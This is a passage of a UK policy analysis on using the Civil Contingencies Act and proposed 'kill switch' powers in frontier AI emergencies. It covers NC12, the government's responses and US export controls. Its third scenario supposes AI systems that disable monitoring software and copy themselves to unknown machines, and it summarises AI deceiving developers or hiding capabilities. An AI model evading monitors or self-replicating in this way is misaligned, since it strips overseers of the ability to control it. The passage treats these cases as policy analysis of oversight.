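In the second case, the AI Security Institute tests a model six weeks before its release and finds that it can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. The institute has more than 100 technical specialists and, according to Narayan's October statement, was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But Narayan also said the government had worked with the developers and the US government to "retain access" to models before release. Ministers might therefore get this kind of warning, but could not count on it.

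No one has yet made a pathogen, but the Act does not require that. An emergency can be a "situation" that threatens serious damage, and ministers could argue that a finished model with a release date already threatens such damage. If they thought the danger would begin only with the release, they would have to say that the emergency was "about to occur", and six weeks is rather long for that phrase. In February 2020 officials expected about eight weeks' notice of the epidemic's peak and raised doubts only about urgency, but the virus had already reached the country.

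It would be easier to show that emergency regulations were necessary than it was in 2020. The House of Lords Library stated in January 2026 that the UK had no AI-specific legislation and regulated AI through the laws that govern its various uses. Boris Johnson could tell MPs that the 1984 Act already gave him the powers he needed for lockdown, but a minister who wanted to stop the release of an AI model would have no obvious equivalent. Officials would surely ask the developer to postpone the release first, and its agreement could make regulations unnecessary.

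With no other statute to use, whether ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act depends almost entirely on urgency. On the 2020 reading of the Act, ministers who have six weeks before the release should introduce a bill instead. That is plenty of time for Parliament to pass a short Act banning the release until the developer has fixed the problem, and MPs could even take evidence on it. If ministers let the six weeks pass without acting, a court might well agree that they had created the urgency themselves.

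The critics' reading does not help ministers much at the start of the six weeks either, because a ban only has to be in force by the release date. The need for it would become urgent as that date approached, or immediately if there were signs that someone was about to steal the model.

Unlike a virus, though, a developer that saw a bill coming could release its model early. If it published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, anyone with suitable computers could use the model and no one could withdraw the weights. It would be sensible to introduce the bill and keep emergency regulations in draft, ready for a minister to sign if the company brought the release forward. In February 2020 the Civil Contingencies Secretariat kept the CCA in reserve in much the same way.

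### Signs of lost control, but no harm yet

In the third case, a developer has automated most of its research. It reports that some of its AI systems have disabled monitoring software and copied themselves to machines its staff cannot account for. As far as the developer knows, the systems have done no damage.

The House of Lords Library distinguishes two ways of losing control of AI systems. People may stop supervising the systems properly, because the systems work too fast or people trust them too much. Or the systems may undermine supervision, for example by deceiving their developers or hiding what they can do. The company in this example may have both problems to some extent. The Library reported in January 2026 that experts thought existing systems could not undermine human control, though the AI Security Institute had found that some of the necessary capabilities were improving. By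 October, Narayan was telling Parliament to prepare for serious incidents in which AI agents "act beyond their instructions".

The first obstacle under the CCA is the definition of an emergency in section 19, which does not list losing control of an AI system among its harms. Ministers would have to connect the loss of control to a harm that is listed. This would be easy if the missing copies were on computers that ran part of the electricity grid. If anyone knew only that a system had evaded its monitors, ministers would be relying on a forecast of what it might do next, and experts disagree about such forecasts. The Act sets no minimum probability for a situation that "threatens" serious damage. A judge would probably accept a grave risk supported by some evidence, especially if the AI Security Institute shared the company's view, but probably not a purely theoretical one.

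A threat to the government's own authority would not be enough, because ministers removed that kind of threat from the draft bill. Ministers also cannot add loss of control to the list of harms, because section 19(4) allows them to add only the disruption of a particular supply, system, facility or service, such as cloud computing.

Emergency regulations also have to open with a statement of what the emergency is. The government commissioned advice on loss of control from the research organisation RAND, which reported in July 2025. According to the House of Lords Library's summary, RAND recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and work out in advance how developers will escalate a warning and contain the system. A minister would find it much easier to write the opening statement and defend it in court if the criteria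 were published and the company's report met them.

The 2020 reading of urgency is hard to apply to a frontier AI emergency because nobody can say by when Parliament would need to act. In 2020 officials had a predicted peak and could count back from it. AI systems might do nothing for a year or might act tonight. If ministers believed they had a week, the 2020 reading would point to passing a bill in a day. If they had no idea how long they had, one official could reasonably argue that there was no proof a bill would come too late, and another that nobody should risk waiting for one.

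The critics' reading gives a clearer answer because it makes urgency depend on when the government needs the power, not on when the harm is expected. If engineers can find and stop the copies today but may not be able to in a fortnight, the need is urgent even if any harm is months away. Officials missed this in February 2020, when they judged urgency by how far off the epidemic's peak was.

Regulations also take effect as soon as a minister makes them, while a bill is public before it becomes law. That publicity is usually a good reason to prefer a bill, but it is a weaker reason if the people or AI systems the law is meant to stop could use the advance notice to evade it.

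### What could ministers order?

If the conditions were met, ministers could order almost anything that might help. The CCA lets them ban specified activities, so they could forbid a company to release a model, continue a training run or let AI agents work without supervision. They could close a data centre to everyone except emergency staff, or take over its equipment. They could make a telecoms company block traffic to particular machines, and require engineers to carry out a shutdown. Regulations can also authorise officials to give spoken orders, which would help if there were no time to draft written ones.

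In Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), the Labour MP Alex Sobel complains that there is "no big red button" for shutting down a dangerous data centre. He may be right that no permanent power exists, but emergency regulations could create a temporary one for 30 days. They could certainly cover closing premises and turning off systems, the main powers in a proposed amendment published by the campaign group ControlAI.

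Seizing a model is more awkward than seizing a building, because the Act refers to confiscating and destroying "property" and English courts have traditionally been reluctant to treat information as property. Ministers could avoid the problem by ordering the company to delete the model or hand over a copy, since emergency regulations can do anything an Act of Parliament can. The CCA allows ministers to take equipment without compensation, but they must also declare the regulations compatible with Convention rights, which include protection of property, so in practice they would probably have to pay.

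Proportionality could restrict ministers more than any of this. One data centre may serve a suspect AI developer, a hospital and a supermarket chain, and a minister who shut down the whole site would need a good reason for not disconnecting only the developer. Banning a model during an AI-driven attack could also weaken the country's defences, because defenders might be relying on it. According to Narayan, two government pilot programmes had used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 software vulnerabilities across 18 departments.

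### Where would the regulations fall short?

Emergency regulations lapse after 30 days, which should be long enough to get through the worst of a cyber attack. The limit is poorly suited to a ban on a training run, because the company could start again on day 31 unless ministers had made new regulations or Parliament had passed an Act. As with a long lockdown, the case for urgency would weaken each time ministers renewed the ban. The lapse would not reverse actions already taken under the regulations, such as deleting a model.

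The maximum prison sentence for breaking emergency regulations under the CCA is three months, and the managers of a company racing to finish a valuable model might accept that risk. The Act also limits fines to level 5, which has meant an unlimited fine in England and Wales since 2015 but remains £5,000 in Scotland and Northern Ireland. Ministers would still be wiser to rely on officials who could enter the site and turn off the machines, rather than on penalties.

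**Geography** is the most serious limit. Smith (2026) points out in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that Britain has no domestic developer of general-purpose models and depends on American and Chinese ones. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so officials could serve an order on its managers there, but its parent company is American and its models can run on computers in many countries.

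An emergency under the CCA can begin abroad. But emergency regulations must specify the parts or regions of the UK where they have effect, and the only places the Act mentions beyond the UK's land are the surrounding seas and the continental shelf. Parliament can pass laws about what people do in other countries, and emergency regulations can do what an Act can, so a lawyer could argue that they can apply to a company in California. Nobody has tested this argument, and even if it succeeded, the regulations would achieve little if the company ignored them.

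In the first case, ministers could block the attack's traffic and disconnect any British machines taking part, but they could not shut down servers overseas. In the second, they could keep the model off the British market. Companies already do that to some extent by choice. Smith cites research that found they had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the US. But a pathogen made abroad with the model's help could still reach Britain. In the third, regulations would work well if the developer's computers were in the UK but hardly at all if they were in Texas. A new Act would have the same difficulty, so this is more a reason to seek agreements with other governments than to prefer a bill.

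### Are these subjects reserved to Westminster?

One objection to using the CCA in 2020 was that the devolved governments were responsible for health. This objection is weaker for AI because many of the relevant subjects are reserved to the UK Parliament.

The Scotland Act 1998 reserves national security, telecommunications, internet services, financial services and electricity supply. The Government of Wales Act 2006 contains similar reservations. Under the Northern Ireland Act 1998, national security stays with Westminster, and the Assembly can legislate on telecommunications, internet services and financial services only with the UK government's consent. Energy is mostly devolved in Northern Ireland, so an attack on the electricity grid there, unlike one in Scotland, would probably affect a devolved subject.

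None of these Acts lists AI as a subject. In Scotland and Wales, anything that is not reserved is devolved, so whether an AI law is reserved or devolved depends on its purpose and effect. A ban on releasing a model to protect national security would almost certainly concern a reserved matter. Rules on how Scottish hospitals use AI would probably be for the Scottish Parliament. Courts have not had to decide whether an AI law concerns a reserved matter.

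Emergency powers in Scotland and Wales are reserved to the UK Parliament, as they were in 2020, so the objection then was about who should decide rather than who legally could. Few people would expect the Scottish or Welsh governments to run the response to a failure of the UK's payment systems, although those governments would be in charge of the hospitals and councils that had to cope with it.

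In the second case, stopping the model's release would be up to the UK government. But if it failed and somebody used the model to start an epidemic, the response would again depend on public health powers divided among the UK's four governments, which could revive the earlier argument over those powers.

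## What AI emergency powers has the UK considered?

The CCA would give ministers wide powers in an AI emergency, but only for 30 days at a time and only once the emergency had begun or was close. In 2025 and 2026 researchers, MPs and peers asked for powers that would exist before an emergency. By early December 2026 Parliament had not enacted any.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank that works on extreme risks, published a report on AI security incidents on 25 September 2025. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* quotes the report's finding that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". The think tank objected that the UK's safeguards relied heavily on AI companies' voluntary commitments while the risk of a major incident kept growing.

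Taken literally, the finding goes too far, because ministers have the CCA, but it is a fairer description of the period before an emergency. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, points out that the AI Security Institute cannot make a company cooperate. If the institute finds a serious risk, it can advise the developer to reduce the risk but cannot require this. If a developer refused to let the institute's testers in, the refusal would not itself cause an emergency, so ministers could hardly use the CCA to force access.

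### Sobel's new clause

The main proposals for new powers were amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The government introduced this bill on 12 November 2025 to update the security regulations for the computer networks behind essential services. The bill extends these regulations to large data centres, IT providers and critical suppliers, and lets a Secretary of State give directions to regulated organisations when a threat to their systems puts national security at risk.

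Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who wanted a "big red button" for dangerous data centres, tabled new clause 12 (NC12) for the Commons report stage in June 2026. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists 11 other sponsors, including seven Labour MPs and two Conservatives, one of them the former science minister George Freeman. The campaign group ControlAI backed the clause.

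NC12 would not have created a shutdown power by itself. It would have allowed ministers to make regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, in an "AI security or operational emergency". The Secretary of State would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that:

- somebody or something had compromised the security or operation of an important computer network
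- an AI system used or deployed by a data centre had caused or contributed to this, whether or not the system was acting autonomously
- the compromise posed a "catastrophic risk".

The clause defines a catastrophic risk as one with "a reasonable likelihood" of causing or contributing to large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services; significant damage to the country's security, defence or intelligence capabilities; or severe, large-scale harm to human life. "Reasonable likelihood" is a fairly low bar for calling a risk catastrophic, and a long failure of card payments could probably meet it.

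The regulations would also have had to require data centre operators to prepare for a shutdown by installing equipment to carry one out, setting up a secure channel for receiving the order, and running regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, operators would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. Breaking these rules would have been an offence. The regulations could have let officials themselves close the premises or turn off the systems if they reasonably believed that somebody was committing the offence or was about to.

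Sobel told the Commons that the CCA was a precedent for such powers. The two are less alike than that suggests.

| | Emergency regulations under the CCA | Last-resort powers under NC12 |
|---|---|---|
| **Test** | The triple lock, plus proportionality | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI has contributed to a compromise that poses a catastrophic risk |
| **Preparation** | Ministers can impose duties only once the conditions are met | Data centres must install equipment and hold exercises in advance |
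| **Parliament** | Both Houses must approve within seven days of laying, or the regulations lapse | Ministers must report within seven days and try to arrange a debate. There is no vote. |
| **Time limit** | 30 days, after which ministers must make new regulations | None in the clause |
| **Courts** | Courts can quash the regulations | The High Court can cancel or change requirements and order compensation when officials use enforcement powers |

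The seven-day rule resembles the CCA's but is much weaker. The Commons could have objected to a shutdown order in a debate, but the order would have stayed in force. Melanie Ward, a Labour MP who supported NC12, told the House that it included proportionality, but its text contains no proportionality test. Ministers would still have had to respect Convention rights, as they must when using any power.

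The right to apply to the High Court is also narrower than Sobel described. Under the text, it arises when officials use their enforcement powers, for example by entering a site and switching off the machines, whereas Sobel said an operator could apply as soon as it received a direction. An operator that obeyed a direction at once would have had to rely on ordinary judicial review, unless the regulations gave it a better remedy.

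The most serious problem is the definition of an emergency. An AI system counts as "used or deployed" only if it is available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to organisations that provide or run essential services. A model that a developer uses only internally would therefore fall outside the clause, even if it had escaped supervision and copied itself to other computers. A dangerous model due for release in six weeks would also fall outside it, because nobody could use it yet and it had not compromised any network.

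Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* quotes Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, as saying that the clause would also help if the government believed somebody was developing superintelligent AI "on UK soil". The power to order a shutdown would not apply to development alone, because it depends on harm to a network from a system that is already in use. The clause does require ministers to report every six months on the development of superintelligent AI, and its rules on preparation cover data centres used for training. Miotti's other example was of attackers using British data centres to launch cyber attacks. The shutdown power would cover this if the AI system they used were widely available.

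Backbenchers write amendments without the government's drafters, so gaps like these are normal, and ministers who liked the idea could have rewritten the clause.

### The government's answer in June

MPs debated the clause on 16 June. In Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network/Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Sobel argued that one major AI-driven attack could cost far more than equipping the "handful of data centres" affected, but he gave no figure for the equipment. His main example was the 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, which disrupted more than 11,000 NHS outpatient appointments and cost at least £32.7 million. He did not suggest that AI had caused that attack or that closing a data centre would have stopped it.

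Kanishka Narayan replied that the Bill already allowed ministers to give directions to regulated organisations. A direction could, for instance, require an organisation to "cease using and isolate an AI model".

This power would be useful if an AI system were malfunctioning inside a hospital or an electricity company. It might also apply to larger data centres, which the Bill regulates. But as Narayan described it, the threat has to come from a compromise of the regulated organisation's own systems. If a criminal rented computers in a data centre and used them to attack a bank, the data centre's own systems might not be compromised. Ministers could direct the bank to protect itself, but it is less clear that they could direct the data centre to cut off the attacker. The Bill also does not require anyone to practise a shutdown.

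Sobel had already said he would not push NC12 to a vote. He asked Narayan for a meeting to discuss it further, and Narayan agreed. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists the three amendments on which MPs voted that day. All three were about other subjects, and all failed. The Commons then passed the Bill without a vote.

A more modest amendment, which MPs also did not vote on, would have made the UK's cyber incident response team share technical information with the AI Security Institute within 72 hours of deciding that an incident materially involved machine learning (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). This would have taken little effort and closed an obvious gap, because the institute's specialists are the officials most likely to understand what the AI system involved was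 doing.

### The refusal in September

The argument resumed when the Bill's committee stage in the Lords began on 1 September. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems and data centres, which he called a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. He also proposes to limit ministers' power, with an amendment in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) that would stop them from using regulations to change how Parliament scrutinises one of the Bill's codes of practice.

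At first the government seemed open to something similar. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported on 4 September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. Four days later Sobel was due to present a separate bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI. The government would not support it, but *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers were still considering narrower measures.

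On 11 September 2026, the government rejected a call for an AI "kill switch". The Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*, Press Association, 2026). Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), summarising a BBC report, explains that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if people could still use it, or build another like it, in other countries.

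A pathogen made abroad could still reach Britain, which is a good argument against relying on a national switch to control the spread of a dangerous model. The remark Hale (2026) used as a headline, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, makes the same point about systems created in the US.

The argument is weaker against the proposals MPs and peers had made, which were mostly about data centres in Britain. The government showed that a switch would not be enough, but not that it would be useless. If attackers are using a British data centre, switching off their machines there stops that part of the attack, whatever is happening abroad. If an AI system is giving dangerous instructions to a British water company, cutting the company's connection to it protects customers even if the model is still running in Texas.

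The government's reasoning would also count against the powers that Howse said ministers were exploring a week earlier. A model would remain available abroad whether Britain restricted access to it or switched it off domestically. Ministers may have wanted a more limited power, or they may have disagreed with each other. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as struggling to decide how far its AI rules should go and which risks they should cover.

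### The government's own amendment

On 12 October the government announced that it might strengthen the Bill after all. Narayan told Parliament that ministers were considering how to deal with AI cyber risks and loss of control, including how to identify and report near misses. He also described an AI Taskforce that reports to the Prime Minister. Its chair is Lord Vallance, who was the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic.

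Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published the same day. He said AI companies should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. Ministers could only request this, because they had no standing power to stop a release.

The government tabled its amendment on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment would help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow. Smith is more critical, saying ministers would gain very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

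These accounts are compatible, since officials can hardly learn why an AI system failed without access to the company that built it. If Smith is right about the clause's scope, it would fill part of the gap that Ritchie identified, because companies could no longer refuse to cooperate. But a power to inspect a company would not itself let officials order it to stop, so an inspector who found a dangerous model might still have to ask the developer to withhold it while ministers decided whether to use the CCA or introduce a bill.

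The amendment would also take time to have any effect. The Bill was not yet law in early December, almost 13 months after its introduction, and the Lords were due to return to it on 7 December. The Commons must agree to any changes the Lords make. Ministers would then have to consult industry and write the regulations.

The October announcement also included a concession on information sharing. In June, ministers had defeated a proposal to stop regulators from sharing information with countries that could not guarantee a fair trial, with MPs voting 246 to 162 against it. The government now proposed to limit sharing to Europe's single market countries, Switzerland and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Ministers had time to change their minds because the Bill was moving slowly.

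### International principles first

On 30 November Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham would also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. In September a parliamentary committee had called for a dedicated British AI bill. Business Quarter reported, however, that Burnham wanted international principles to come first.

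This order makes sense for rules on developing frontier AI, since most developers are abroad, but less sense for emergency powers. Britain does not need other countries' agreement to require its own data centres to practise a shutdown, and an emergency could happen while the G20 is still negotiating.

The government does not appear to have an AI equivalent of the draft Pandemic Flu Bill. In its October announcements, it mentioned neither a draft emergency bill nor an exercise like Cygnus, which led officials to write the flu draft. Narayan called the work on incidents involving AI agents "first steps". Officials could be keeping a draft private, as they did with the flu bill. If they have no draft, they would have to write one during the crisis. In 2020, drafting took about three and a half weeks even though officials started from the flu bill.

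### How the US stopped two models

The US government has shown that a country can restrict frontier models without a law written for the purpose. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare, a US publication on national security law, reported that OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The analysis described the result as a licensing system in practice, although an executive order had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

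Export controls exist to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, so they were an odd tool for this. In his office's *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu says the models' hacking abilities had forced the department to invoke an export law "awkwardly". Lieu wanted a purpose-made law instead, which would make companies report serious failures and set out a series of official responses, from slowing a system down to shutting it off. In early September that proposal was still at a very early stage in Congress, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

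Both governments used a law already in force, the US for AI and the UK for lockdown. But Parliament had rewritten the UK's 1984 Act with epidemics in mind, whereas Congress did not design export controls for an AI model that might endanger Americans.

British MPs drew different lessons from the American order. Ward cited it in support of NC12, arguing that even an administration hostile to regulation had seen the need to step in. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, cited it as a warning about depending on American technology, because the order had cut off users outside the US. Onwurah's point is stronger for Britain. The US could act quickly because the developer, Anthropic, was American and had to obey, but a British minister who gave the same order would be relying on the company's goodwill.

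The order also means that Britain could face an emergency if it lost access to an AI system that hospitals or banks had come to depend on. A paper publicised by the University of Surrey calls this danger a "foreign kill switch". It recommends running frontier AI on local computers, adding the loss of access to national risk registers, and negotiating guarantees between governments instead of commercial contracts. None of these would help ministers stop a dangerous system. Running more models locally could even give them more to switch off, though it would also put those models within reach of a British order.

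### Should Parliament pass the powers in advance?

The best reason to legislate early is that some preparations are impossible once a crisis has started. Emergency regulations could order a data centre to shut down immediately, but they could not ensure that it already had the right equipment or that the staff on duty knew how to disconnect one customer without cutting off a hospital. The Cabinet Office said in October that a major incident involving AI agents could develop faster and spread more widely than the incidents governments are designed to handle. An untested shutdown procedure would be a serious weakness in such an incident.

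Scrutiny is another reason. Parliament has had more than a year to examine the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, compared with three sitting days for the Coronavirus Bill. A committee with time to read NC12, for example, would surely have noticed that it did not cover internal models. Members passing a similar clause in a day might miss the gap, and ministers could then discover it when they tried to use the power.

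But Parliament could also spend a year writing powers for the wrong emergency. The Coronavirus Act's drafters had a plan for influenza and still had to go back to every department to ask what COVID-19 required. AI is changing faster than pandemic viruses, and a definition based on data centres could be out of date within a few years if capable models ran on ordinary office computers. Broad wording would avoid this problem but give ministers more discretion. NC12 already gave them broad discretion, because it left most of the detail to regulations and set no limit on how long a shutdown could last.

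A permanent switch could create its own security risks. In the June debate, Graeme Downie, a Labour MP, warned that a manufacturer under Chinese state influence could remotely disable the communications modules inside British vehicles, cranes and payment terminals. A government channel for shutting down data centres would be a similarly attractive target, because an attacker who could forge the minister's order would not need to break into each data centre separately. NC12 required the channel to be secure, but a legal requirement would not guarantee that it was. Requiring staff to confirm the order by phone would make a shutdown slower but the channel harder to abuse.

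These objections apply mostly to a permanent power to order shutdowns, and the need for that power is also the weaker part of the case for NC12. In a fast-moving attack, ministers could probably get the same power from the CCA within hours, with a vote in Parliament a week later. But the CCA cannot supply the preparation. Parliament could require data centres to hold exercises, list which essential services depend on them, and be able to isolate a single customer, without giving ministers a permanent power to order shutdowns. The Bill already lets ministers make regulations about the security and resilience of the organisations it covers, so these requirements might not need another clause.
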